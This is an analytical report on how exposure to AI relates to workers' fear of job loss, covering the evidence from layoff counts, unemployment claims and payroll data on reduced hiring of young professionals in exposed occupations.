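Fear also varies with how AI affects the speed of people's work. Anthropic had Claude rate how much AI had changed each user's speed, from 1 for much slower, through 4 for no change, to 7 for much faster. Plotted against these ratings, perceived threat formed a U-shaped curve. Above the curve's lowest point, users felt more threatened the more AI had sped them up, perhaps because they could see their jobs taking fewer hours. Users whom AI had slowed down were also more likely to feel threatened.

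The workers whom AI slowed down were not the calmest, so fear does not come only from watching AI do one's job well. Some of them were artists and writers who found AI too rigid to help with their own work but expected its spread to make work harder to find. An illustrator in that position is judging whether clients will accept a cheaper picture that the illustrator considers worse, and can learn little about that from trying the tool.

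In the follow-up survey, Anthropic compared people who hand whole tasks to Claude with people who work through tasks alongside it. Those who handed over whole tasks expected AI to do more of their work within a year, but they were more optimistic about its effect on their pay, job security and chances of finding a new job. They were also more likely to say that AI was raising the market value of their skills.

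Enthusiasts may simply delegate more work to Claude. The result barely changed when the researchers controlled for how long people had been using Claude, but that is a weak measure of enthusiasm. The sample was also unusual, with about 30% of respondents working in computing or mathematics and another 23% in management. Only 12% of the linked sample were women. A self-employed consultant who hands a day's work to Claude can keep the fee or take on another client, while an employee who does the same may worry that the firm no longer needs them.

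### What managers change

Good management weakens the link between AI use and fear. Makridis found that employees who strongly agree that their organisation cares about their wellbeing, or that they feel respected at work, are six to seven points less likely to expect displacement. Nearly all of this difference comes from frequent AI users, while people who rarely use AI are about equally afraid under good and bad management.

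Frequent AI use added 6.8 points less fear among workers who gave the highest rating for respect than among other workers. The reduction was 11.1 points among those who felt most strongly that the organisation cared about them, according to the Gallup article, but the largest reduction in the working paper is 9.0 points. Either figure is large compared with the roughly 19% of all workers who expect displacement.

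The title *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* implies that managers cause the difference. They may do so by explaining what the technology is for. But employers who treat people well may also be less inclined to replace them, and their employees may know it. In that case, the calmer workers have correctly understood their employer's intentions rather than been reassured by a manager. Fear may also come first and lead workers to rate their organisation as uncaring.

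### Following the same worker over time

Gallup's panel includes the same people in several rounds, so Makridis could compare workers with themselves. In simplified form, the method fits this equation:

engagement = worker's usual level + effect of the survey round + b × fear + error

Here "engagement" is a score for how involved people are in their work. "Fear" is 1 if a worker thinks their job is at least somewhat likely to disappear, and 0 otherwise.

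Suppose a paralegal feels safe in 2024 and scores 4.0 out of 5 for engagement, then becomes afraid in 2025 and scores 3.8. A gloomier colleague is afraid in both years and scores 3.0 both times. Their scores differ by a full point in 2024, but much of that gap may be due to personality. The estimate of b instead uses changes within each person, so it includes the paralegal's fall of 0.2 but nothing from the colleague, whose fear never changed.

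When workers were afraid, their engagement was 0.20 standard deviations lower than when the same people were not afraid, and their job satisfaction was 0.19 lower. Their burnout was 0.18 higher, and they were 4.1 percentage points more likely to be actively looking for another job. The drop in engagement would move someone from the middle of the workforce to about the 42nd percentile, a noticeable but not dramatic change.

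Following the same workers over time rules out explanations based on anything that stays constant, such as a pessimistic character or type of job. It does not rule out events that affect both fear and engagement. If a firm loses its biggest client, its staff may become less engaged and more afraid, regardless of what AI can do. A bad week could also make a worker answer every question on the same questionnaire more negatively. The method does not show whether fear or burnout came first, because workers who are already burnt out may start to expect the worst. Only people whose fear changed contribute to the estimate, so it provides little information about those who are always or never afraid.

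### Learning, reading or insecurity

People who use AI may be more afraid because using it shows them what it can do. The follow-up survey offers some support for this. Anthropic's respondents said AI could do a larger share of tasks alone when they worked in occupations with higher exposure, on both the theoretical and the observed measure, and when they delegated more of their work to AI. So users seem to know whose tasks AI can do, though those who delegate the most are not the most pessimistic.

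People in exposed jobs may also read more about AI, and none of these studies recorded what people read. Makridis found that the link between management and fear remains after allowing for trends in each occupation. That would remove the effect of news that alarms all programmers equally, but not the effect of news that mainly reaches those who already use AI every day and follow every new model.

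Job insecurity might instead come before AI use. A translator who is losing clients may take up AI to work faster and cut prices, and a firm planning to cut staff may push those who remain to use it. To test which comes first, researchers could start with workers who are neither afraid nor frequent users, and see whether use in one survey round predicts fear in the next better than fear predicts later use.

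Temperament could explain part of the link in any study that questions each person only once. Jacobs warns that a general tendency to be anxious may lead people both to expect to be replaced and to give other gloomy answers. The comparisons of the same worker over time avoid that problem, but they do not show how much of the overall fear comes from anxious people.

The four-country survey allows a rough estimate of how much fear is unrelated to exposure. It found fear among 29% of manual and service workers and 37% of all workers. If the 29% is a general level that all workers share, it accounts for more than three quarters of the overall figure. This probably overstates the role of general mood, because class is a crude measure of exposure and some manual workers have good reason to expect automation. In the interviews with Claude users, the least exposed quarter mentioned a threat a third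 as often as the most exposed quarter, so by the same reasoning a general level would explain only about a third of the mentions among the most exposed.

The two estimates differ partly because people who rarely think about AI will still answer a direct question about it, while in an open interview people talk about what is already on their minds. Exposure seems to be a better predictor of who raises the subject unprompted than of who agrees when a pollster asks about it. On this evidence, workers know fairly well whose tasks AI can do. They have much less information about whether their employer will replace them, and seniority, management and temperament can influence that judgment most.

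## Whether the fear matches layoffs

American workers expect AI to eliminate many of their jobs, but most comparisons of occupations more and less exposed to AI have found no clear rise in job loss. These comparisons are less precise than summaries of them suggest, however, and they can't rule out substantial losses in the occupations where AI can do the most.

### The fear in detail

Respondents to the survey by Hartley and colleagues put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20% on average. The average was 25% among people who used generative AI at work and 18% among those who didn't. The survey had 25,146 respondents in six quarterly waves, but non-users were asked this question only in the March 2026 wave, so their average and the overall one are based on roughly a sixth of the sample. Respondents who had never heard of generative AI weren't asked the question.

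Individual answers varied widely. Among non-users, 53% put the risk below 5%, as did 40% of users. The non-users' average was 18%, so the other 47% must have averaged about 35%. Most of the fear therefore comes from a minority who see a serious risk, although some of them may have answered 50% because they had no idea.

Among people of similar age, education, race and gender in the same broad occupational group, ten extra hours of AI use a week were associated with a 3.2-point higher estimate of the risk. Hartley and colleagues also divided users at the median level of fear and found that the two halves differed in how they used AI. The less fearful half were more likely to use it for writing (48.5% against 33.9%), while the more fearful half were more likely to use it for programming (16.9% against 12.8%) and technology design (18.9% against 12.9%).

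Hartley and colleagues suggest that people who use AI to draft text experience it as help, while people who watch it write code or design systems see it do the core of their job. Answers from two professions fit this. Lawyers and judicial clerks who used AI put their risk at 10.9%, and software and web developers put theirs at 26.4%. The samples are small, though, with 69 lawyers and clerks and 228 developers, including those who did not use AI. The survey also did not ask whether a task was central to the respondent's job, as writing is for a translator or a journalist.

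### Comparing the fear with ordinary job loss

Hartley and colleagues write that 20% slightly exceeds the share of workers who lose a job for any reason over two years, but their own figures imply that this share is about 29%. They cite a government household survey in which 16% of workers lost a job within one year, so 84% did not. If the risk is the same in the second year, including for people who lost a job in the first, about 71% (0.84 × 0.84) go both years without losing a job, and the other 29% lose at least one.

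The real two-year rate is lower if the same people lose jobs repeatedly, as seasonal workers often do. But for the rate to fall to 20%, only 4 of the 16 percentage points of job loss in the second year could come from people who had kept their jobs in the first. Three quarters of the people who lost a job in the second year would have to have lost one in the first year too, which is hard to believe of a whole workforce.

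Comparing the fear of AI with workers' other expectations is more reliable. In a 2024 New York Fed survey, which Hartley and colleagues also cite, workers put their chance of losing their job for any reason within a year at 13%. That compounds to about 24% over two years, so AI would account for about four fifths of all the job loss workers expect. Elsewhere, Hartley and colleagues put the yearly figure at 16–18%, which would lower AI's share to between 60% and 70%. The surveys asked different people at different times, and a question that names only AI may prompt higher answers. Still, workers seem to regard AI as the main threat to their jobs.

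Judging by layoff counts, AI plays a much smaller part in job losses than feared. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites government figures showing that US employers laid off 1.6 million people in September 2026, or 1% of payrolls. That implies payrolls of about 160 million people. If one in five lost a job to AI within two years, that would be 32 million people, or about 1.3 million a month on average. Monthly layoffs would have to rise by about 80%, unless most of the losses came near the end of the two years.

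### What happened in exposed occupations

Hartley and colleagues looked for an effect of AI by comparing about 85 occupational groups before and after the release of ChatGPT, using the difference-in-differences method. They converted Eloundou and colleagues' exposure score into predicted adoption, the share of an occupation's workers who would use AI if use depended on exposure alone. An occupation with about 30 more points of exposure has ten more points of predicted adoption.

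They had good reason to avoid actual adoption, because a publisher that is losing money might push its editors to use AI and also dismiss some of them. AI use and layoffs would then rise together even if AI had caused neither the losses nor the dismissals.

The table shows the change associated with a ten-point increase in predicted adoption. The last column gives the most harmful effect inside the 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

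| Outcome | Period | Best estimate | Most harmful value not excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job postings | February 2021 to February 2025 | −2.7% | about −8% |
| Workers moving into unemployment each month | February 2021 to November 2025 | +0.14 points | +0.37 points |
| Workers leaving the labour force each month | February 2021 to November 2025 | +0.03 points | +0.17 points |

None of the three estimates differs significantly from zero, although all three are in the direction of harm. For scale, about 1.1% of workers move from a job into unemployment in a typical month. The results stayed insignificant when Hartley and colleagues changed which occupations they included, or compared only the most exposed quarter of occupations with the least exposed.

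The test did find a large effect when Hartley and colleagues replaced the theoretical score with Massenkoff and McCrory's observed exposure. Postings fell by about 11% for every ten points of adoption, a result that chance would produce less than once in a hundred times. They distrust this result because observed exposure is built from actual use, which may be highest where firms were already cutting costs. Their worry is fair, but the theoretical score can hide a real effect because it counts many tasks for which nobody yet uses AI. Even with observed exposure, separations did not rise significantly, so the finding concerns demand for new staff more than the job security of existing staff.

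### How much the null result rules out

A result that does not differ from zero can still be compatible with a large effect. The upper limit for moves into unemployment is 0.37 percentage points a month for ten points of adoption. At that rate, about 8.5% of workers would lose their job to AI over two years (1 − 0.9963²⁴), in addition to any job losses in the less exposed occupation.

Ten points of adoption is also a modest gap. The invented technical writers and roofers in the earlier example were 70 points apart in exposure, which corresponds to about 24 points of predicted adoption. For that gap, the upper limit is an increase in job loss of about 0.88 points a month, or 19% over two years. Hartley and colleagues write that they can rule out "anything close to the substantial displacement" that people fear, but their interval does not rule it out for occupations this far apart. The upper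 limit is an extreme value, and the same interval includes a small fall in job loss.

The test also compares occupations with each other, so the best comparison is with the difference in fear between them, which was five points over two years. If both groups were exactly right, workers in more exposed jobs would lose them more often, by about 0.2 points a month. With a ten-point gap in adoption between the groups, the data can't rule that out, because they only exclude differences above 0.37 points a month.

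The periods hardly overlap either. The earliest answers about fear date from 2025 and refer to the following two years, while the data on job postings end in February 2025 and the data on separations end in November 2025. The comparison therefore covers the effects of the models of 2023 to 2025, but not those of the much stronger models of 2026.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, set a more concrete standard for such results. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, employed Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI for 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours and reported saving 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. Each hour of use therefore saved roughly a third of an hour. Meng and Chen asked what would happen if employers turned every saved hour into fewer jobs, and whether existing data could exclude that. Their model is:

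change in log employment = −q × share of work time done with AI

For small changes, a change in log employment is close to a percentage change. If all saved time became job cuts, q would be about 0.36, and employment in an occupation that does 20% of its work with AI would fall by 0.36 × 20%, or about 7%.

Meng and Chen then re-estimated an employment comparison first made by the Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale, and found it allows values of q up to 0.39. A second comparison, based on work by the economist Bharat Chandar, allows values up to 0.45, against a benchmark of 0.35. Neither comparison rules out that employers have turned all the saved time into job cuts.

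These limits depend on the strong assumptions that employment responds to AI use in the same way in every occupation and that AI hours are proportional to observed exposure. Meng and Chen also made several choices after seeing the results, and the margins are small. One variant excluded the benchmark with 499 simulated samples but not with nearly two million.

Their standard also limits how much displacement could plausibly have happened. If AI saves 2.2% of all working hours and every saved hour becomes a job cut, about 2% of jobs disappear. Workers expect a loss nine times as large. Reported time savings could miss some displacement, for example when a company replaces a call centre with an automated system that the remaining staff never use. But the job losses that might not show up in the employment data are small compared with what workers fear on average.

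### Evidence from California and Denmark

Unemployment insurance claims record individual layoffs much faster than household surveys do. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) sorted the state's new claims by how exposed the claimant's last occupation was to AI. The most exposed occupations accounted for 27.8% of claims in 2017–2019 and 30.3% in 2023–2025. The researchers found no statistically significant rise in the share of claims from exposed workers, and no surge in the number of those claims up to May 2026.

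Some groups that include many experts did worse. In highly exposed occupations, claims from people with a bachelor's degree rose from about 13,000 a month in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. In the San Francisco Bay Area, claims from highly exposed occupations rose by more than half and also stayed high.

AI probably did not cause the first part of this rise. The peak came only eight months after ChatGPT's release, when technology firms were also reversing their pandemic hiring. In the Bay Area, the average exposure of claimants had started to rise several months before the release. Hyman and colleagues think the pandemic explains the later years less well, but they don't confidently attribute those claims to AI.

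They also checked that AI layoffs would show up in claims. At six large employers that had announced "AI-driven" mass layoffs, claims from staff had been running at about 100 a week and jumped in the week of the cuts. About 58% of the affected employees filed claims within ten weeks. This shows that mass layoffs at large firms show up in claims. It doesn't prove that AI caused these layoffs, because the researchers relied on company statements and press coverage to choose the employers.

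Unemployment claims leave out many of the workers in question. The system doesn't cover self-employed workers, such as freelance translators and illustrators. Young people often haven't worked long enough to qualify, and an engineer who finds a new job within weeks may never claim. Claims among the workers it does cover did not surge in the autumn of 2026. The California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) puts claims from highly exposed occupations at about 49,800 a month in October, 1.3% fewer than in September.

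Danish data allow a sharper test because they identify who uses AI. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked large surveys on chatbot use to government records of pay and hours. They consider Denmark a good test case because its workers took up generative AI early and its labour market is flexible. Most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots in some form, and workers reported getting more done. Employers had reorganised tasks, but Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or recorded hours two years after ChatGPT's release, and they could exclude effects larger than 2%.

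Meng and Chen cite figures in which Danish AI users reported saving about 3% of their time. On a simple reading, a 2% limit is tight enough to show that employers had not turned all of that time into shorter hours or job cuts. The Danish evidence is stronger than the American on this point, but it ends in late 2024. It could also miss a translator who never uses AI and loses clients who use it, because that translator would count as a non-user.

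### Workers who say AI cost them a job

Holy Cross Magazine's *How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?* presents the work of sociologist Jeff Dixon, who had the polling company YouGov survey 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, Dixon writes in Fortune (2026). That is about 38 people, and the margin of error is roughly one percentage point. The 3% works out to less than 1% of workers a year, while an expectation of 20% within two years implies about 10% a year.

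The 3% could be too low or too high. A survey of workers tends to miss people who lost a job and have not found another. The laid-off people it does reach may not know why their employer let them go, and someone who reads about AI layoffs every week may assume AI was the reason.

Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) describes a poll in which 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. This is far higher than Dixon's figure but need not contradict it. If 3% of people have lost a job to AI and each respondent thinks of ten people, including themselves, the chance that at least one of the ten has lost a job this way is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. A small number of real layoffs can therefore lead to widespread fear, because each one can alarm everyone who hears of it.

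The workers who fear AI most may not be the ones most likely to lose their jobs. In Gallup data reported by the staffing firm 4 Corner Resources, technology workers who used AI less than monthly had a predicted layoff probability of 18%, compared with 6% for those who used it at least monthly. But Hartley and colleagues found that AI users were more afraid than non-users. Users' lower predicted layoff risk may be due to their AI skills, but employers may also give AI tools first to the teams they intend to keep.

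### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Most news stories about AI layoffs rely on counts from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that companies hire to help dismissed staff find new work. It adds up the job cuts that US employers announce and sorts them by the reason the employer gives. The counts cover planned cuts, and nobody checks whether AI can do the jobs being cut.

Employers attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on Challenger's count. That was 21% of all announced cuts and 160% more than in the same period of 2025. Challenger has counted 214,218 such cuts since it began tracking AI separately in 2023.

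However, announced cuts are a small part of all layoffs. The 2026 figure comes to about 13,000 a month, less than 1% of the 1.6 million people employers laid off in September. If Dixon's 3% applied to everyone on a payroll, nearly 5 million people would have lost a job to AI since 2023, more than 20 times Challenger's count. Small firms rarely announce their cuts, and workers can be wrong about why they lost their jobs, so the true number could be far from both figures.

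The monthly figures also vary widely. Employers attributed 1,265 cuts to AI in October 2026 (Cameron, 2026, *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*) and 20,992 in November. Procter & Gamble may account for much of the increase. In November the consumer-goods company announced plans to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Consumer-goods companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, and employers across all industries announced 15,790 cuts in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters. If most of these cuts are part of its plan, the November count includes job losses that will be spread over four years.

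Total announced cuts were 41% lower than in the first eleven months of 2025. Much of the drop came from government, where cuts fell by 92%, but cuts elsewhere also fell by more than a fifth. If AI had added layoffs to those that would have happened anyway, the total outside government should have risen, unless other causes weakened at the same time. Some employers may instead be blaming AI for cuts they would have made regardless.

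Chief executives have a motive to blame AI for layoffs. Saying that AI has made 1,000 people unnecessary makes a company seem more modern than admitting to weak sales or overhiring in 2021. Kate Fortmueller, who studies film and television labour at Georgia State University, told Cameron that AI often looks like a "convenient boogey-man that CEOs use to justify the cuts they want". Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports a useful standard from Challenger and the labour-data company Lightcast, that a layoff plan must name the work AI changes. A plan that names the invoices or test scripts software will handle is more credible than one that refers generally to efficiency.

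Other employers have reasons to keep quiet about AI. Mentioning it can anger staff, unions and politicians, and frighten the employees the company still needs. 4 Corner Resources points out that employers usually tell dismissed workers the reason is restructuring or cost-cutting, even where AI influenced the decision. In March 2025 New York became the first state to ask about AI, with a checkbox, on the notices employers must file before mass layoffs, according to Willison (2026). Investors seldom read these notices, so a company gains little by blaming AI there and may prefer not to put the admission on record.

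In Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Andy Challenger of Challenger, Gray & Christmas says that consumer-goods makers and insurers now also cite AI for layoffs, and that they connect it with long-term plans for how work gets done. Such plans are harder to dismiss as excuses for one bad quarter, but they are also forecasts, and companies' forecasts about AI have been poor. In McKinsey's surveys, far more respondents expected AI to cut jobs than later reported cuts. Two thirds said in 2026 that AI had changed their organisation's total employment little or not at all over the past year.

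### Whether the losses are only delayed

In November 2026, Goldman Sachs economists acknowledged that the wave of AI layoffs people feared at the start of the year had not come. Lichtenberg reports that they expect one more year of little hiring and few layoffs before AI displacement "begins to have a larger impact". New unemployment claims averaged 195,000 a week over four weeks, the lowest such average on record.

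The bank bases its argument for later losses on past recessions. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerk, secretary and machine operator, fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover. A plausible reason is that while business is good, managers have little cause to reorganise a department and risk losing people who are hard to replace. In a recession they have to cut jobs anyway, and may then discover that software can do the work.

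Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs estimates that AI could displace up to 9% of workers during the whole transition. That would be about 14 million people on today's payrolls, but it is less than half the share that workers expect within two years. The forecast is also hard to test, because a recession would set off the losses and Goldman does not predict one. It expects the economy to grow by 2.4% in 2027. Even a fall in exposed jobs during the next recession would not show that AI was the cause. Meng and Chen note that young workers in exposed occupations also lost ground around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, long before generative AI.

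Supporters of the delay argument can also point to how slowly computers changed offices. Language Log's *AI: Not taking jobs yet?* quotes the Yale Budget Lab's observation that computers became common in offices only about a decade after their release, and took even longer to change how offices worked. If AI follows that timetable, one would expect few layoffs in the first four years even if it eventually displaces many people. AI still accounts for only about 6% of working hours, so the effect of much heavier use remains untested.

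Sceptics accept that AI can do many tasks but doubt that jobs disappear as a result. The economics blog Noahpinion argued in September 2026 that people don't fully understand how they create value at work. They see AI take over tasks they recognise and overlook everything else their employer pays them for. In a Census Bureau survey the blog discusses, 44% of firms using AI said it supplemented an employee's work, 10% said it did a task an employee used to do, and 11% said it introduced a task nobody had done before. Most firms reported no change in employment, and more reported an increase than a decrease.

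Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, also suggests that the human part of a job may grow, as people do less of the core task and more checking and supervision. He compares work to a sandwich whose filling shrinks while the bun gets bigger. According to Willison, Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor have also argued that software engineering shows no threshold of AI ability beyond which mass layoffs follow. If engineers have avoided mass layoffs despite facing few regulatory barriers to using AI, most other professions should be even safer.

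The political writer Richard Hanania offers a less flattering explanation, which is that managers keep staff because they like having people to boss around, want someone to share the blame with, and don't want to feel bad about cutting jobs. These motives could protect employees for years, though a recession or a new owner could quickly end that.

The sceptics' evidence is stronger for the economy as a whole than for individual experts. Noahpinion cites an estimate by The Economist that AI has created about a million American jobs, five times the number of layoffs attributed to it. Many of those jobs are in building and equipping data centres, and an illustrator who loses clients cannot easily become an electrical contractor. Overall employment can therefore hold up while the illustrator's fear comes true. The Census survey has a similar limit because it counts firms, so a small firm that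 hires one person counts as much as a large one that dismisses a thousand.

The two sides disagree most about what will happen to the remaining human work as models improve. If clients still want a person to check the result and take responsibility for it, cheaper drafts could bring experts more work. If models also become reliable enough to check their own work, the remaining human work, the bun in Narayanan's sandwich, will shrink too. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Unemployment was 4.1% in October 2026, but his forecast extends to 2030.

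Layoff counts also miss stagnant hiring, which is where workers have felt the effects so far, according to Lichtenberg.

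## Whether fewer young professionals are being hired

An employer can displace people without dismissing anyone, by recruiting fewer beginners. An imaginary accounting firm has 100 junior staff. Each year 30% of them are promoted or leave for other jobs, and the firm recruits 30 replacements. Then software begins to prepare the routine tax returns, and the firm recruits only 20 people a year. It has 90 juniors after one year, 83 after two and 78 after three, without laying anyone off. The number promoted or leaving each year also falls, from 30 to 25, because the firm has fewer juniors.

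Applicants whom a firm turns away because of software may never learn the reason, and neither layoff counts nor unemployment rates reliably include them. To find this kind of displacement, researchers have to count how many young people hold jobs in each occupation, month by month.

### The 19% shortfall

The best-known counts come from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms employing more than 26 million Americans. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, followed firms that used ADP continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The study sorted occupations into five groups by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure score and tracked employment by age in each group.

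They found no widespread displacement. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, by contrast, employment fell by about 11% between 2022 and 2026 in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. If it had also grown by 10% in the exposed jobs, for every 100 young workers in those jobs in 2022 there would have been 110 in 2026. There were 89, which is about 19% fewer (89 / 110 = 0.81).

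The 19% shortfall is relative to less exposed occupations, so it is not a count of lost jobs. If young employment in those occupations had stayed flat, the shortfall would be 11%. The other eight points depend on the assumption that young programmers and clerks would otherwise have done as well as, for example, young home health aides, whose numbers have grown strongly.

By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in the data to July 2025. Earlier versions of the study highlighted figures of 13% and 16%, which came from a regression that allowed for changes at each firm. Comparing the old 13% with the new 19% therefore exaggerates how fast the gap has grown.

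Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. A general collapse in demand for software or office work should have reduced their employment too.

Young workers are too small a group for their job losses to be noticeable in national totals. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the ADP figures every month, people aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of employment in its sample in November 2022. About 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups. An 11% fall in employment among those workers amounts to roughly 0.5% of all jobs at these firms (0.074 × 0.57 × 0.11).

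Women in this age group are more likely than men to work in exposed occupations. In the most exposed group, employment of young women has shrunk by 4.5% a year since ChatGPT's release, compared with 2.5% for young men. But young women have also done worse in the least exposed occupations, where their employment has grown by 1.3% a year and men's by 2.7%. The difference in growth between the most and least exposed occupations is similar for both, at 5.8 percentage points for women and 5.2 for men.

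### Fewer hires, not more departures

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also use ADP's records to separate hiring from departures. Since 2022, both have slowed across all ages and levels of exposure. The departure rate of young people in highly exposed jobs fell at least as much as that of their peers in the least exposed jobs, whereas a wave of dismissals would have raised it. The employment gap between the two groups came from differences in hiring, which is compatible with the null results on layoffs.

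Young people who started in jobs exposed to AI did not receive noticeably lower base salaries than those who started in other jobs. Among employees who stayed at the same firm, real base pay grew a little more slowly in exposed occupations, but this was true at every age. The payroll figures leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed professions, so employers may have cut these forms of pay without it showing in the data.

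Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic found a similar slowdown in hiring in data that do not come from ADP's clients. They used the government's monthly household survey, which covers the same people for several months in a row, to count how many 22- to 25-year-olds reported a job they had not held the month before. About 2% of young people a month started work in occupations with no observed exposure, and that rate stayed stable. The rate of entry into the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point, and the two rates visibly diverged in 2024.

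Young people's rate of entry into exposed occupations has averaged 14% lower since ChatGPT's release than in 2022. The result is only just statistically significant, and workers over 25 saw no such fall. Young people who did not enter these occupations may have stayed in their old jobs, found different ones or returned to education. People also make mistakes when they report job changes, so a small effect in this survey deserves less confidence than a large one in payroll records. Still, in both sources, the change appears in hiring and mainly affects the young.

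### Delegated tasks and codified knowledge

An exposure score does not show whether AI takes over a job or makes it easier, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues examined Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. They classify a use as automation when the user hands Claude a task, and as complementary when the user works through the task with Claude.

They then compared how employment changed in occupations with different amounts of automation and complementary use, holding overall use of Claude constant. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of automation. The difference was about 4 points for those aged 26 to 30 and less than 1 point for those aged 41 to 49. Complementary use had no clear relationship with young people's employment, but for workers in their forties it was associated with growth about 2 points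 higher.

This is the strongest evidence in the study that AI is involved, because high interest rates would not obviously affect jobs whose tasks people delegate to Claude more than others. It is still a correlation, and the lack of hiring could have caused the automation, since a manager who cannot get approval for a junior hire may start delegating the work to Claude.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that beginners suffer most because they mainly offer codified knowledge, which is documented and can be taught from books, such as the rules of contract law. Language models learn from text, so they should be better at reproducing codified knowledge than tacit knowledge, which comes from practice, as when a lawyer senses that a client will walk away over one clause but sign the rest.

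To test this, they scored each occupation on how much it relies on codified and tacit knowledge. Formal education requirements, mathematics, law and data analysis raised the codified score, while required experience, on-the-job training, coaching and resolving conflicts raised the tacit one. Entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, and employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge.

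The theory's claim about beginners is weaker than it looks. When the researchers controlled for the share of graduates in each occupation, the link between codified knowledge and slower growth was no longer significant, so it may only reflect that graduate jobs did badly. The link between tacit knowledge and senior employment remained significant after the same adjustment.

### How well the payroll sample represents the country

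ADP's clients are not a random sample of employers. The sample has too many large firms and manufacturers and too few shops and restaurants. It also excludes firms that opened or closed during the period, although including them made little difference to the results.

The American Community Survey, a large yearly government survey, shows a much smaller gap than the ADP data. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment grew 2.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, a difference within the margin of error. The comparable gap in the ADP data was 13.2 points.

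Most of the disagreement between ADP's payroll records and the survey comes from education, health care and public administration. In those sectors, young people in the most exposed jobs are 7 points behind in the payroll records but 25 points ahead in the survey. Part of this gap may be an artefact, because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey in 2024 to account for immigration. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources nearly match, at 23 points in the payroll records and 21 in the survey.

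That agreement matters for experts because many engineers, accountants, lawyers and analysts work in those industries. The 19% figure is a poor estimate for all young Americans in exposed jobs, but data from outside ADP also point to a large gap in the office professions.

### Explanations other than AI

None of this establishes that AI caused the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues summarize the August revision in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), where they call their results descriptive patterns and say they cannot yet answer the causal question definitively.

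The table gives their estimates of how much more slowly employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew from November 2022 to June 2026 in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Each estimate accounts for a different rival explanation.

| Allowing for | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | −19.3 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | −17.4 points |
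| Remote work | −15.2 points | −18.5 points |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 points | −5.9 points |
| All three | −8.0 points | −5.1 points |

Of the three controls, only education makes a large difference. Controlling for it shrinks the gap by half or more, and with all three controls, neither estimate differs significantly from zero.

Pandemic school closures may have left recent graduates less prepared, or something else may have weakened the market for them, and AI would then be wrongly blamed. But if AI is best at what universities teach, the share of graduates partly measures exposure to AI, and controlling for it removes some of the effect the researchers want to measure. Graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation in the least exposed fifth, so the data offer few cases that could distinguish between these explanations. The estimate with all three controls is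 also imprecise. Its standard error is 5.7 points, so anything from about −19 to +3 points fits the data reasonably well.

One piece of evidence suggests that education isn't the whole explanation. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, employment in the more exposed jobs also fell relative to less exposed jobs, both for young people and for other workers up to the age of 30.

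### Whether the decline began too early

Job security in AI-exposed occupations began to worsen before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT cannot have caused that decline. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, used monthly unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the chance that a worker in each occupation and state was claiming benefits. That chance is normally 20% to 80% lower in exposed occupations than in unexposed ones, but the gap shrank sharply from early 2022 and disappeared in some later quarters. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the risk in the most exposed occupations levelled off instead of rising faster.

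New graduates rarely qualify for unemployment benefits, so Frank and colleagues also studied more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onwards entered AI-exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes. This gap appeared before ChatGPT was released, in some cases as much as a year earlier.

Their evidence from university syllabuses fits poorly with the theory about codified knowledge. After ChatGPT's release, graduates whose courses covered more of what language models can do found their first job sooner. Those who entered highly exposed occupations also started on higher pay. However, the result excludes anyone who found no job within three years, and the pay figures are estimates from a commercial model, not recorded salaries.

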